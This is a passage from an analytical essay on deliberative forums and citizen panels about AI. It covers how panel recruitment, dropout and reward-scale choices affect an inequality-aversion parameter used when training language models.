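| United States | Use past conversations without informing the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

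The German result is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the effect comes from a fall in the control group, which started 0.70 points above the participants. If chance explains part of this gap, the two groups would tend to move closer together on a second questionnaire even without deliberation. German participants and controls differed significantly at the start on 13 of 36 proposals, compared with no more than three in any other country.

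Chang and colleagues report 144 such effects across the four countries, 30 of them statistically significant. About seven would be significant by chance if the forum had changed nothing, so some of the shifts are probably real. The lab also stresses that unchanged opinions reflect considered judgment, because participants had heard the arguments against them.

This kind of control group cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds, because participants read the briefing, talked to one another and heard from experts, while the controls did none of these. Some self-selection also remains in the comparison, since only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second questionnaire.

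### What changed, and what participants learned

Many of the shifts in 2023 favoured user consent and control. Opposition to chatbots that use past conversations without informing the user rose by 11 to 16 percentage points in every country. Other results varied by country. In Spain, the share who wanted chatbots to be human-like rose from 38% to 54%, while in Germany it fell slightly.

A later Meta forum, in November 2025, covered AI wearables such as smart glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on its 319 American participants. Their views shifted most on whether workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses on their premises. The average rating rose from 6.5 to 7.8, and the share in favour from 63% to 80%. Support for having no rules in those settings fell from 27% to 17%. The report compares participants with a control group before the event but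 does not give the control group's later ratings, so these figures may include changes that would have happened without the forum.

Support can also rise with little change in the average rating, as it did for a proposal that the glasses should work out what to record but ask permission first. Support rose from 41% to 46%, but opposition also rose, from 29% to 33%. Most of the change came from people who had previously answered "don't know" or given no answer, whose share fell from 15% to 4%. A similar fall on a question about α, the inequality-aversion parameter, would be valuable even if the average stayed the same, because more people would have been able to answer.

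Participants learned definitions more readily than they learned how the technology works. The share who knew what a hallucination is (a false or nonsensical output from a language model) rose from 38% to 55%. Only 13% could identify the kind of data language models use, about the same as before. Distributive questions may be closer to understanding how the technology works, since people have to work out what a number implies for different groups rather than recall a definition.

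The report also shows how quickly opinion can change outside a forum. Before discussion, 50% of American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% in 2025. Discussion raised the share by 5 points in 2023 and 9 points in 2025. The two samples contained different people, but the 12-point drop between them was larger than either forum's effect. If views about distribution change as much, a developer would need to repeat a poll on α every few years.

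### Forums on AI agents

Meta's 2024 forum concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, who considered 19 proposals, and a control group of about 1,000. Participants preferred agents that let users choose what the agents remember, report on the tasks they complete and ask clarifying questions before producing anything. After discussion, participants were less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive. The share who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in four of the countries but by only 1 point in South Africa.

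In November 2025 the lab expanded its work beyond Meta with the Industry-Wide Forum, which brought in Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the reviewers who checked the briefing material for balance included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had worked with Anthropic on its public constitution.

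Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it directly rather than guessing from their location or language. Both accounts describe the findings without giving the before-and-after ratings that would show how far discussion produced these views.

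The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a broader agenda, but no results appear to be public as of early October 2026. The page for the lab's July symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum.

### A poll on algorithms that make decisions

Algorithms that screen job applicants, tenants or patients often determine who gets something scarce. Unlike chatbots and smart glasses, which mostly affect their users, these algorithms affect people who had no say in using them. Colorado passed a law on such systems in 2024. GovTech reports that the law would require developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks and algorithmic discrimination, and that legislators delayed enforcement from February to the end of June 2026.

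The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national poll on the law's proposals in October 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build and use AI.

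With groups this small, the Colorado part of the poll could detect only large effects. If the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, an effect in Colorado would have to be about 1.1 points to reach statistical significance. Only one of the 144 effects in Meta's 2023 forum was that large. For the national sample, the threshold would be about 0.55 points.

The subject is closer to distribution than anything in the company forums, but a rule against discrimination does not determine α. It restricts the grounds on which an algorithm may treat people differently. A hiring system could follow the rule and still direct every improvement to applicants who already had good prospects, as long as it did not select them on prohibited grounds.

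### The missing distributive question

None of the 36 proposals with published ratings from the 2023 forum involved a trade-off between total benefit and benefit to the worse-off, and neither did any proposal in the American report on wearables. The published summaries of the other polls don't mention a question about this trade-off either, although they could have left one out.

The closest questions in 2023 were about which organisations' perspectives a chatbot should draw on. One version would let it use the user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". Another would exclude perspectives that violate human rights or marginalise some groups. German support for the second version rose from 58% to 70%, while support for the first stayed at about 30%. However, the rise in the second version's average rating was not statistically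 significant compared with the control group. These answers suggest that many people would forbid a chatbot from helping to marginalise a group, but they do not show how much people would give up to improve that group's position, because neither version mentioned a loss to anyone else.

The wearables discussions did involve real distributive trade-offs. Most participants opposed glasses that record continuously without asking, largely over bystanders' privacy, but they were more supportive when continuous processing would help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings. Much like the choice between policies A and B, this is a trade-off between a large benefit to a small, often disadvantaged group and a smaller loss to many others. The questionnaire covered only continuous recording in general, so participants who would allow it only for blind users could not indicate that.

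Clarifying questions take more effort from users but improve service for people with minority tastes, a trade-off that Park, Donahue and Raghavan modelled. Participants in the 2024 forum liked clarifying questions, perhaps only because they wanted better answers for themselves. Nobody asked them how many extra questions they would accept so that an assistant could serve others better.

The purpose of the forums probably explains the gap. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, says that the exercise would "improve product market fit" as well as build trust. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* names the competing values as convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. A company can learn about all of these by asking people what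 they want as users, but to learn about α it would have to ask them to judge between other people.

### Asking about α before and after discussion

To measure α, the poll could use the three choices between A and B in which only the size of the better-off group changes. Participants and the control group would answer them before and after the event. The lab's usual rating scale would not measure α, because an average of 7 out of 10 for "the developer should choose policy B" shows how strongly people approve of B, but not how much weight they give the worse-off.

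The figures below are invented to show how organisers could read the results.

| Implied α | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | 45% | 30% | 45% | 44% |
| 0.38 to 1.4 | 20% | 38% | 20% | 21% |
| 1.4 to 2.4 | 10% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Above 2.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No α fits | 15% | 5% | 15% | 15% |

Among people with consistent answers, the share of participants above 0.38, the switch point for equal groups, rises from 47% to 68%, while the controls' share rises by 1 percentage point. The participants' median moves past the switch point, so a developer following their answers would train policy A after the first questionnaire but policy B after the second.

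This shift could mean that participants came to care more about the badly off, or that they understood the question better. Better understanding alone could raise the figure, since the most confused respondents in Layard and Oparina's survey had an α near zero. The fall in inconsistent answers from 15% to 5% would suggest better understanding, but it could not explain the 15-point drop in the lowest range. Some people in that range may have picked A every time without thinking. Organisers could detect this by varying which policy comes first and asking people to explain what each choice means for both groups.

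A third group could receive the briefing and practice questions but skip the discussion. If its answers shifted as much as the participants' did, a developer could get the same result from a well-designed survey at much lower cost.

Discussion may not bring people closer together. In the 2023 forum, the gap between Brazilian men and women on human-like chatbots grew from 7 to 14 percentage points, while a gap between Spanish men and women on romantic uses of chatbots shrank from 19 to 12. If the spread of α did narrow, organisers would have to check whether the small groups had converged on the same value. For example, three people in one group might start at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and all finish at 0.3, while three in another start at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and all finish at 0.8. The overall range would narrow from 0.1–1.0 to 0.3–0.8, but the first group would now favour policy A and the second policy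 B, although most members of each group favoured B before the discussion.

Such a pattern would suggest that people had followed whoever was persuasive in their own group. If most groups instead moved towards the same value, a more likely cause would be something they shared, such as the arguments or the briefing. Telling these cases apart requires many groups as well as many people. Three hundred participants in groups of ten provide only thirty separate discussions, and members of the same group are not independent evidence of how discussion changes people's views.

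## Who sits on the panels and how that moves the result

In the UK survey by Layard and Oparina, the estimated inequality-aversion parameter, α, is 0.55 for people aged 18 to 34 and 0.36 for people aged 55 and over. With groups of equal size, policy B ranks above policy A once α exceeds about 0.38, so a panel drawn only from the younger group would choose B, and one drawn only from the older group would choose A. Every method of recruitment makes it easier for some people to take part than for others, so a panel can lean towards one age group even though no organiser would deliberately recruit only the young or only the old.

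### Invitations, quotas and the lottery

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually send out thousands of invitations. The people who accept form a pool, and an algorithm draws the panel from that pool at random, within quotas. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree. Many combinations of volunteers meet such quotas, and recent algorithms choose among them so that volunteers' chances of selection are as equal as the quotas allow.

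Volunteers' chances of being selected can still differ widely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 volunteers left school early, and the quotas reserve 20 of the 100 seats for early school-leavers. Each of the 50 has a 40% chance of a seat, while each of the other 950 has a chance of about 8%. The panel has the right number of early school-leavers, but all of them accepted an invitation to discuss policy, and they may think differently from early school-leavers who didn't.

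Anthropic and Meta recruited through survey companies instead of by mass mailing. Meta used YouGov, which draws on online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. The Brussels organisers held a lottery, but only among volunteers. *A citizen jury for socially acceptable AI systems*, published by FARI, the Brussels AI institute that helped run the jury, reports that more than a hundred people responded to online and street campaigns. The table compares the panels.

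| Exercise | Size | Population | Selection | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chatbot rules, 2023 | 1,002 | US adults | Matched on age, gender, income and geography | No data on race; nobody unfamiliar with generative AI |
| OpenAI's response rankings, 2025 | About 1,000 | Residents of 19 countries | Wide spread of ages, education and AI use | English readers only; about a third in the US |
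| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Volunteers from YouGov's panels, weighted afterwards | Meta chose the countries; 39% of those invited came |
| Meta's wearables forums, 2025 | About 550 | US and India | Described as representative | Two countries |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 | US and India | Described as nationally representative | Two countries |
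| Brussels jury on electricity | 20 | Residents of the Brussels region | Lottery among volunteers, balanced on traits such as age and socio-economic status | Nine attended the last session |

The descriptions of the two forums in the US and India come from their organisers, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta. The wearables figure combines about 300 Americans and 250 Indians, according to the lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

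Eligibility rules kept some people off the panels. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's team had trouble with the data from pilots open to everyone, so it asked candidates whether they had read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, and excluded those who had not. The paper cites a March 2023 Pew survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. If familiarity was still at about that level during recruitment, the filter removed around four adults in ten. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias, although they could write their explanations in their own language. Both filters made the data easier to use but excluded people whom an assistant may serve badly.

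Chang and colleagues report that only a third of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's 2023 forum were interested in taking part. If YouGov had invited all of them, a turnout of 39% would have brought in about 13 of every 100 people interviewed. The control group came from the same interested third, so a comparison with the other two-thirds would better show how typical the participants were. One sign of self-selection is that about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, only seven months after the Pew survey.

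YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population on age, gender and education. In Brazil, 26 of the 336 participants, or 7.7%, had no more than a primary education. Their weighted share in the comparison with the control group is 21.7%, which implies that each of their answers counted nearly three times. Weighting can correct an average this way, but it cannot change the discussions, in which few participants had so little schooling. Organisers also cannot weight a jury's joint recommendation, because it contains no individual answers.

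### When members drop out

Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting. Assos and colleagues examined records from 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada, and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. They point to illness, failed childcare and last-minute work, which are harder to deal with when money is short. Online events have similar losses. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups of a national deliberative poll completed the final questionnaire.

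Many organisers keep alternates on standby, and some choose them by the same quotas as the panel. This can leave too few alternates from the groups most likely to drop out. Suppose a 20-member jury has five members under 35, each with a 30% chance of dropping out, and 15 older members, each with a 5% chance. With four alternates in the same proportions, one younger and three older, there is a 47% chance that the organisers could not replace every dropout with someone from the same age group. With two alternates from each age group, the chance falls to 19%.

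Assos and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses alternates by considering many traits at once. It uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts, and finds the alternates who come closest, on average, to restoring all the quotas. Considering traits together reduces the number of alternates needed, because one who is both young and without a degree can count toward two quotas.

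In simulations where the algorithm knew each person's true probability of leaving, it needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as an organiser who could pick from the whole pool after seeing who had left. With the actual dropouts from the three US assemblies, the algorithm did best in one. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, probably in part because the estimated probabilities were far off. Only seven of the 25 assemblies had recorded traits consistently enough to use for training.

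The method also loses some of the randomness that justifies a lottery. It picks alternates by calculation, so some volunteers have no chance of getting a seat as an alternate. Someone who guessed which traits were in demand could also gain a place by misreporting their own.

### What a skewed panel does to α

The survey by Layard and Oparina allows a rough estimate of how much a panel's age mix matters. Its sample was 27% aged 18 to 34, 33% aged 35 to 54 and 40% older, and weighting the three groups' medians by those shares gives 0.44. Meta's Brazilian participants were much younger, and weighting by their ages gives 0.48. An average of group medians is not the median of everyone, so only the difference of about 0.04 is useful here. Adding it to the survey's overall median raises that median from 0.48 to 0.52. The next table applies the same method to other panels. Its Brazilian and German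 rows combine British views with the unweighted ages of the Brazilian and German participants.

| Trait | Estimates of α | Skewed panel | Median α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 (18–34), 0.46 (35–54), 0.36 (55+) | Brazilian ages: 47% under 35, 19% over 54 | 0.52 |
| Age | As above | German ages: 20% under 35, 52% over 54 | 0.46 |
| Sex | 0.49 (men), 0.38 (women) | Three-quarters women | 0.45 |
| Household income | 0.44 (under £20,000) rising to 0.54 (£60,000 or more) | Twice as many people in the lowest band | 0.47 |
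| Own life satisfaction | 0.53 to 0.57 (4 or below), 0.48 to 0.53 (5 to 7), 0.32 (8), 0.24 (9), 0.14 (10) | Twice as many people at 4 or below | 0.51 |
| Own life satisfaction | As above | Twice as many people at 8 or above | 0.41 |

All six panels would still choose B, but this depends on starting from 0.48. At the survey's lowest overall estimate, 0.39, the German ages, the surplus of women and the surplus of satisfied people would each switch the choice to A on its own.

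Organisers who worry that a panel is too comfortable have reason to check life satisfaction as well as income. Aversion to inequality hardly varies from the least satisfied people up to those at level 7, then drops sharply. Adding very satisfied people therefore moves the median about three times as far as adding dissatisfied ones. Income works in the opposite direction, with better-off households more averse to inequality (a higher α). This may be partly because more educated respondents found the questions clearer, and the income estimates do not adjust for that difference.

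The shifts cannot be added together, because the traits overlap. Widowed respondents, for example, have an α of 0.17, but many of them are also old. Ordinary quotas also omit some relevant traits. People who give money to charity have an α of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for those who do not, and a panel with four donors in every five members would have a median of about 0.52. People who give up a weekend to discuss AI might resemble donors, or they might equally resemble people who volunteer their time, whose α is about the same as everyone else's.

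### How much chance adds

Even a perfect lottery produces unrepresentative panels by luck. If a share p of the population holds a view, the standard error of that share in a random sample of n people is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If panel members are chosen at random, the standard error for a view held by half the population is about 11 percentage points with 20 people and 1.6 points with 1,000. With the nine jurors who attended the last session in Brussels, it would be about 17 points. Quotas reduce this error only as far as the chosen traits predict people's answers.

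Suppose 55% of the population prefers B to A. A random jury of 20 would have a majority for A about 25% of the time and would split evenly another 16% of the time. A random group of 1,000 would have a majority for A less than 0.1% of the time.

The same applies to α itself. The standard error in the UK survey was 0.013 with 2,068 people. If it grows in the usual way as the sample shrinks, it would be about 0.02 with 1,000 people and 0.13 with 20. In a jury of 20, sampling error could therefore matter more than any of the skews in the table, and adding members would help more than refining the quotas. In a poll of 1,000, the larger skews matter more than sampling error, so better recruitment is worth paying for. Small juries are better suited to giving reasons or choosing a principle than to estimating what the public thinks α should be.

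### Whose views should count

All of this assumes that the panel has a defined population to match. For a system used worldwide, there are at least three options: the citizens of one country, the system's users, and the people it affects most.

A national panel is the easiest to organise, because census data supply the quotas. Layard and Oparina found no significant differences in α between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and concluded that one set of weights could serve the whole UK. That may not hold across countries. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, Polish groups set income floors about twice as high as North American groups did.

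Users live with the assistant's behaviour, and a developer can easily reach them. But a panel of users leaves out people who stopped using the assistant because it served them badly. If half of the worse-off group in the example stopped using it, that group's share of users, and so of the panel, would fall from a half to a third. A developer could then find support for policy A among users partly because people harmed by the policy had left.

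CDDRL at Stanford bases deliberative democracy on the idea that people affected by a policy should have a say in it. FARI applied a similar standard in Brussels, where the people most affected by a local brownout are easy to identify. It is harder to tell who is most affected by a general assistant, because an answer about medicine can affect a patient who has never used the assistant, and different policies may affect different people most.

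It is hard to represent the whole world with a sample of about 1,000 people. About a third of OpenAI's 1,000 participants lived in the United States, whereas a sample matching the world's population would have included about 40 Americans. The ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a survey in which people also vote on one another's ideas, had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The organisation states that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Separate national panels provide more information about each country, but someone must then decide how to combine them. Pooling the two wearables samples, for instance, would give an American about five times as much influence as an Indian, because India has about four times as many people as the United States but supplied fewer participants.

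### Extra seats for the worst-off

There is a case for giving the worst-off more seats than their share of the population when a panel is deciding how much they should count. About 8% of the UK sample rated their lives at 2 or below. A random jury of 20 would have no such member 19% of the time, and would often have only one, who might find it hard to speak up. These members also know from experience what the others have to imagine. *Collective Constitutional AI* makes a related point, that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognise it.

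The objection to extra seats for the worst-off is that doubling their votes gives them priority before anyone has argued for it. Opponents of a high α could reasonably call the result rigged. Supporters can reply that a proportional panel also lets people judge their own case, since the comfortable majority decides how much of its own benefit to give up. The UK estimates suggest that neither side has much to gain, because doubling the share of dissatisfied people moves α by only about 0.03. The organisers would also have to define "worst-off", and choosing low income over low life satisfaction would reverse the shift.

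Organisers can set a group's influence on the discussion separately from its influence on the result. Suppose people at level 4 or below make up 20% of the population and receive 40 of 100 seats in a deliberative poll. If organisers then count each of their answers as one half and each of the others as one and a third, the worst-off hold 40% of the seats but have 20% of the weight in the result. The weighting loses some precision, making the result about as reliable as one from 86 equally weighted people. A jury could use the same method if its members voted individually on α, but not if it had to agree on a single text.

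### Agents in place of participants

AI agents could in principle speak for people who cannot attend. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) with 746 people from Prolific, using US quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant tried three procedures for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion.

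Participants' satisfaction averaged 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire after each procedure, and their other two measures of satisfaction imply 58% and about 40%. None of the procedures included a discussion among humans, and participants split evenly when asked to compare that option with agents.

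In a further 5,947 discussions, all between agents representing simulated people, agents told to write more or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to what their person wanted. Agents that stated preferences in numbers also gained influence, as did those that spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. On a panel about α, someone who told their agent "at least 1" might therefore have more influence than someone who asked it to look after people at the bottom.

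Simulated people are a weaker substitute than agents that have interviewed a real person. Anthis and colleagues had a language model write life stories from US demographic data, and they do not present the results as forecasts of human behavior. When these personas discussed rules for swarms of AI agents, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. A panel of them might agree on α just as quickly, but this wouldn't show that real people would. A basic test would be to give simulated versions of the UK respondents the same dials and check whether α falls with age and high life satisfaction, as it does among the real respondents.

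An agent that has interviewed a member could be more useful when that member has to miss a session. It would represent the views of someone who might otherwise drop out because of a sick child or an unexpected shift at work. But the member would miss arguments that might have changed their mind. In the budget task, people's own preferences moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. That difference is small, but it might be larger in a session with other people in the room.

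## From a chosen principle to a trained model

Suppose a panel has settled on α = 0.48, the median from the British survey. The developer could put this number into the formula that scores the model during training, though staff would still have to decide what scale it applies to. Or the developer could write a sentence about priority for the worse-off into its constitution or Model Spec, in which case staff or the model would have to decide how much priority the sentence requires.

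### Groups, reward models and a common scale

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict how highly they would rate a response, and training steers the assistant towards high-scoring responses. To apply α, the developer could train a separate reward model for each group of users and combine the groups' average scores in a power mean with exponent p = 1 − α = 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

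The result depends on how staff divide users into groups. The levels for policies A (2, 10) and B (4, 7) treat worse-off and better-off users as separate groups. If staff instead grouped users by country, and every country had equal shares of the two, each group would average 6 under A and 5.5 under B, so A would rank higher at every α. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, accept this dependence on grouping. They apply the isoelastic formula to public health outreach and give each person the average level of their community, partly because isolated individuals are hard to reach.

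The groups' scores also need a common scale, which comparisons do not provide. In the usual statistical model, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11, so the data do not determine the zero point. The size of a unit reflects how reliably a group picks one response over another, which may differ from how much the better response helps them. If the better-off group's reward model happened to produce scores twice as large, A would become (2, 20) and B (4, 14), and A would win at α = 0.48. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the general point that comparisons alone need not identify average utility.

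Developers still make these choices if they leave α out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a single reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors contains an implicit rule for combining preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities, citing a theorem by Harsanyi. When utilities are added, raising every level by the same amount never changes a ranking. This technical advantage disappears once α is above 0.

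### How the zero point changes the verdict

The next table adds 10 to every level and keeps α at 0.48.

| Levels | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy | α at which the ranking switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 10), B (4, 7) | 5.27 | 5.40 | B | 0.38 |
| A (12, 20), B (14, 17) | 15.76 | 15.47 | A | 1.15 |

Nobody's gain or loss has changed, but the better-off group's level is now only 1.7 times the other group's, down from five times under A. A small gain to the worse-off group therefore counts 1.3 times as much as the same gain to the better-off group, down from 2.2 times. Staff would need to add only about 1.2, rather than 10, to reverse the verdict, so relabelling a 0-to-10 scale as 2-to-12 would be enough.

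Whoever sets the zero therefore shares in the panel's decision, perhaps without realising it. *Projection Optimization* sets it by assuming that some baseline policy has a known average reward, so choosing the baseline also chooses the zero. The power mean also cannot handle negative rewards, so one of the comparison methods tested in the paper replaces them with zero. That method performed poorly, possibly because training gets no signal from improvements below zero. It would be a particularly bad choice for a distributive principle, since raising the worst-served users from −3 to −1 would not count as an improvement.

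Other settings can have the same effect. Park and colleagues found that, under extreme aversion to inequality, it is best to ask users no questions in the theoretical model but every question in the sushi data. The amount deducted for each question largely explains the difference. A user who answers all ten questions ends at level 0 if each subtracts 1 unit, and at level 7 if each subtracts 0.3.

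A panel could help choose the zero point if staff described it in ordinary terms, for example as the level at which having the assistant is no more useful than having none. Staff would then have to calibrate each group's reward model to that level, using ratings or tests as well as comparisons.

### Who has set α in language-model research

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 build an explicit aversion to inequality into language-model training. In each project described here, the researchers or an algorithm set the value.

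*Projection Optimization* fine-tuned LLAMA2-7B with α at 0.5 and at the maximin limit. It suggests that developers could learn the exponent from data, but the researchers fixed it in their experiments. They combined rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, so α balanced qualities of a response rather than the interests of different people. *GTAlign* (2025) trains assistants on the product of two welfare scores, one for the user and one for the language model itself. This corresponds to α = 1 if both scores count equally, but with only one score for the user, the results provide little evidence about distribution among users.

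*APPA* (2026) replaces a fixed parameter with weights that the algorithm updates during training, raising the weights of groups whose rewards have lagged behind. When the groups' rewards are similar enough, it switches to a plain average. A panel would have no α to set under this method, although it could debate how similar the rewards must be before the switch. Even that threshold could depend on the zero point, because *APPA* measures the gap between groups relative to their average reward, and adding 10 to every reward raises the average but not the gap.

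*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of what α does to a trained model. The researchers used synthetic user profiles, called personas, and assumed that a developer could afford human labels for only 20% of the comparisons between responses. An AI model labelled the rest. The welfare function determined which personas received the human labels, and the researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the combined data. A persona's level was 1 minus the average squared error in its labels.

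Ding and colleagues compared α = 0 with α = 6. They also gave a randomly chosen tenth of personas either normal or double weight, and added 0.5 to every level. Across four combinations of settings, each measure of how well the trained model predicted the preferences of personas in the training data varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. Their method of selecting comparisons made a larger difference, beating random selection by at least 0.37 points.

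With an α of 6, a small gain to a group at level 2 would count more than 15,000 times as much as the same gain to a group at level 10. The effect was much smaller here because the personas' levels were close together. In the African collection, before any human labelling, the lowest tenth averaged 0.7705 and all personas averaged 0.8187. The table shows how much more a small gain counts for the lowest tenth than for the average persona, based on these averages.

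| Zero point | Lowest tenth | Average persona | Relative weight at α = 0.48 | Relative weight at α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 0.5 added, as in the study | 1.2705 | 1.3187 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| With nothing added | 0.7705 | 0.8187 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| Zero at the accuracy of a 50–50 guess | 0.0205 | 0.0687 | 1.8 | about 1,400 |

The third zero point is at least as natural as the other two, but the formula would fail for any persona whose preferences the AI predicted worse than a coin toss. If a panel had chosen α = 0.48 for this system, its decision would have produced only a 2% difference in weight under the study's own zero. The effect on the trained model may also have been small because the welfare function influenced only the choice of data, not the reward itself.

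### Choosing among displayed outcomes

A panel could avoid much of this by choosing among outcomes directly. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* describes an algorithm that produces a short menu of policies covering every α from 0 to the maximin limit. It finds the best policy for a very high α, then lowers α until that policy's score might fall below a set fraction of the best available. It then adds a new policy and repeats. In a healthcare example with a fraction of 0.60, the menu contained three policies. Bar charts showed how each affected people of different ages and education levels, compared with a baseline policy.

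The case study in Sitka, Alaska, by Rahmattalabi and colleagues shows what such a choice might look like. They used their formula to select people who would spread information about landslide risks. Depending on the parameter, the largest gap between communities in the share of people reached ranged from 4%, with a 36% loss in total reach, to 26%, with a 5% loss.

Menus can leave out options that a panel would want to see. If the algorithm had only A and B to choose from and used a fraction of 0.60, its menu would contain only B. Even at α = 0, where A is best, B scores 5.5 to A's 6, or 92% of the maximum. The panel would see A only if the fraction were above 0.92. The zero point of the reward scale also matters, because adding a positive constant to every reward makes the policies' scores relatively closer and can shorten the menu.

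Training also involves far more trade-offs than a panel could review, so the developer would still need a formula to extend the panel's choices to new cases. Staff could fit α to those choices on the scale used in training. A preference for B would imply an α above 0.38 on the original scale and above 1.15 after adding 10, and either version would reproduce the choice. The error comes from taking α from one scale and using it on another. Two fitted versions could still disagree about cases the panel had not seen, so the panel should also judge some of those.

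### Principles written as sentences

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the grader model applied each principle by choosing between two responses to the same prompt. This works reasonably well for qualities that are visible in a response, such as politeness. A distributive principle is harder to apply this way because both responses usually go to the same user, while the choice between A and B involves a gain for some users and a loss for others.

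The principle can matter when a single conversation involves people with conflicting interests. For example, a landlord might ask the model for a letter to a tenant who is behind on rent. The model could write a draft that would recover the money faster or one that would give the tenant time to find help. "Prioritise the worst-off" favours the second draft if the tenant is poorer, but it does not specify how large a loss to the landlord would be too much, so the grader has to decide.

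A model used as a grader may interpret a vague sentence in a way that the panel would reject. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which language models allocate resources, found that the models leaned strongly towards maximising the total, often producing severe inequality. Persuasion and restrictions on their reasoning easily changed their allocations. More recent models may behave differently, but a developer would need to test the grader before relying on its interpretation.

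The document could express α = 0.48 more exactly by stating that a small gain to someone at level 2 counts 2.2 times as much as the same gain to someone at level 10. It would also have to describe life at those levels and include worked cases, because otherwise the grader could not place the landlord and tenant on the scale.

A principle's influence also depends on how often the grader applies it. *Collective Constitutional AI* considered using principles with broader support more often in training but decided against it. If a grader drew evenly on 75 principles, a single principle about the worst-off would guide about 1 comparison in 75. A developer could therefore publish the panel's exact wording and still give it very little influence.

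There is some evidence that written principles change behaviour. The Public model in *Collective Constitutional AI* explained the scientific consensus when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the Standard model declined to answer. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity. The Public model also tended to agree with public principles when researchers quoted them, but a model can agree with a principle without following it. None of these tests measured whether a model would accept a loss for one person to help someone worse off.

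Researchers could also test a distributive sentence by comparing paired models in this way. They would train one model with the sentence and one without it, then measure how well each serves the worse-off and better-off groups. If adding the sentence raised the worse-off group's score from 2 to 4 and lowered the better-off group's from 10 to 7, the model trained with it would have behaved as though α were above 0.38.

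### What an outside check would require

An outsider could not work out α from the finished model alone, because α ranks options and the finished model is only one of them. A result of (4, 7) is consistent with α = 0.48 if the developer rejected (2, 10), but not if it rejected (3.9, 20). The outsider would also need each group's estimated level under each rejected policy.

| Material | What it would help to detect |
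|---|---|
| The panel's verdict, with its groups, scale and zero, dated before training | Later changes to what the panel decided |
| The training code and settings, including α, group weights, constants and treatment of negative rewards | A number applied on a different scale |
| Each group's results, measured without the training reward models | Gains that exist only in the reward scores |
| A second model trained with a different α and otherwise identical | A parameter that has no practical effect |

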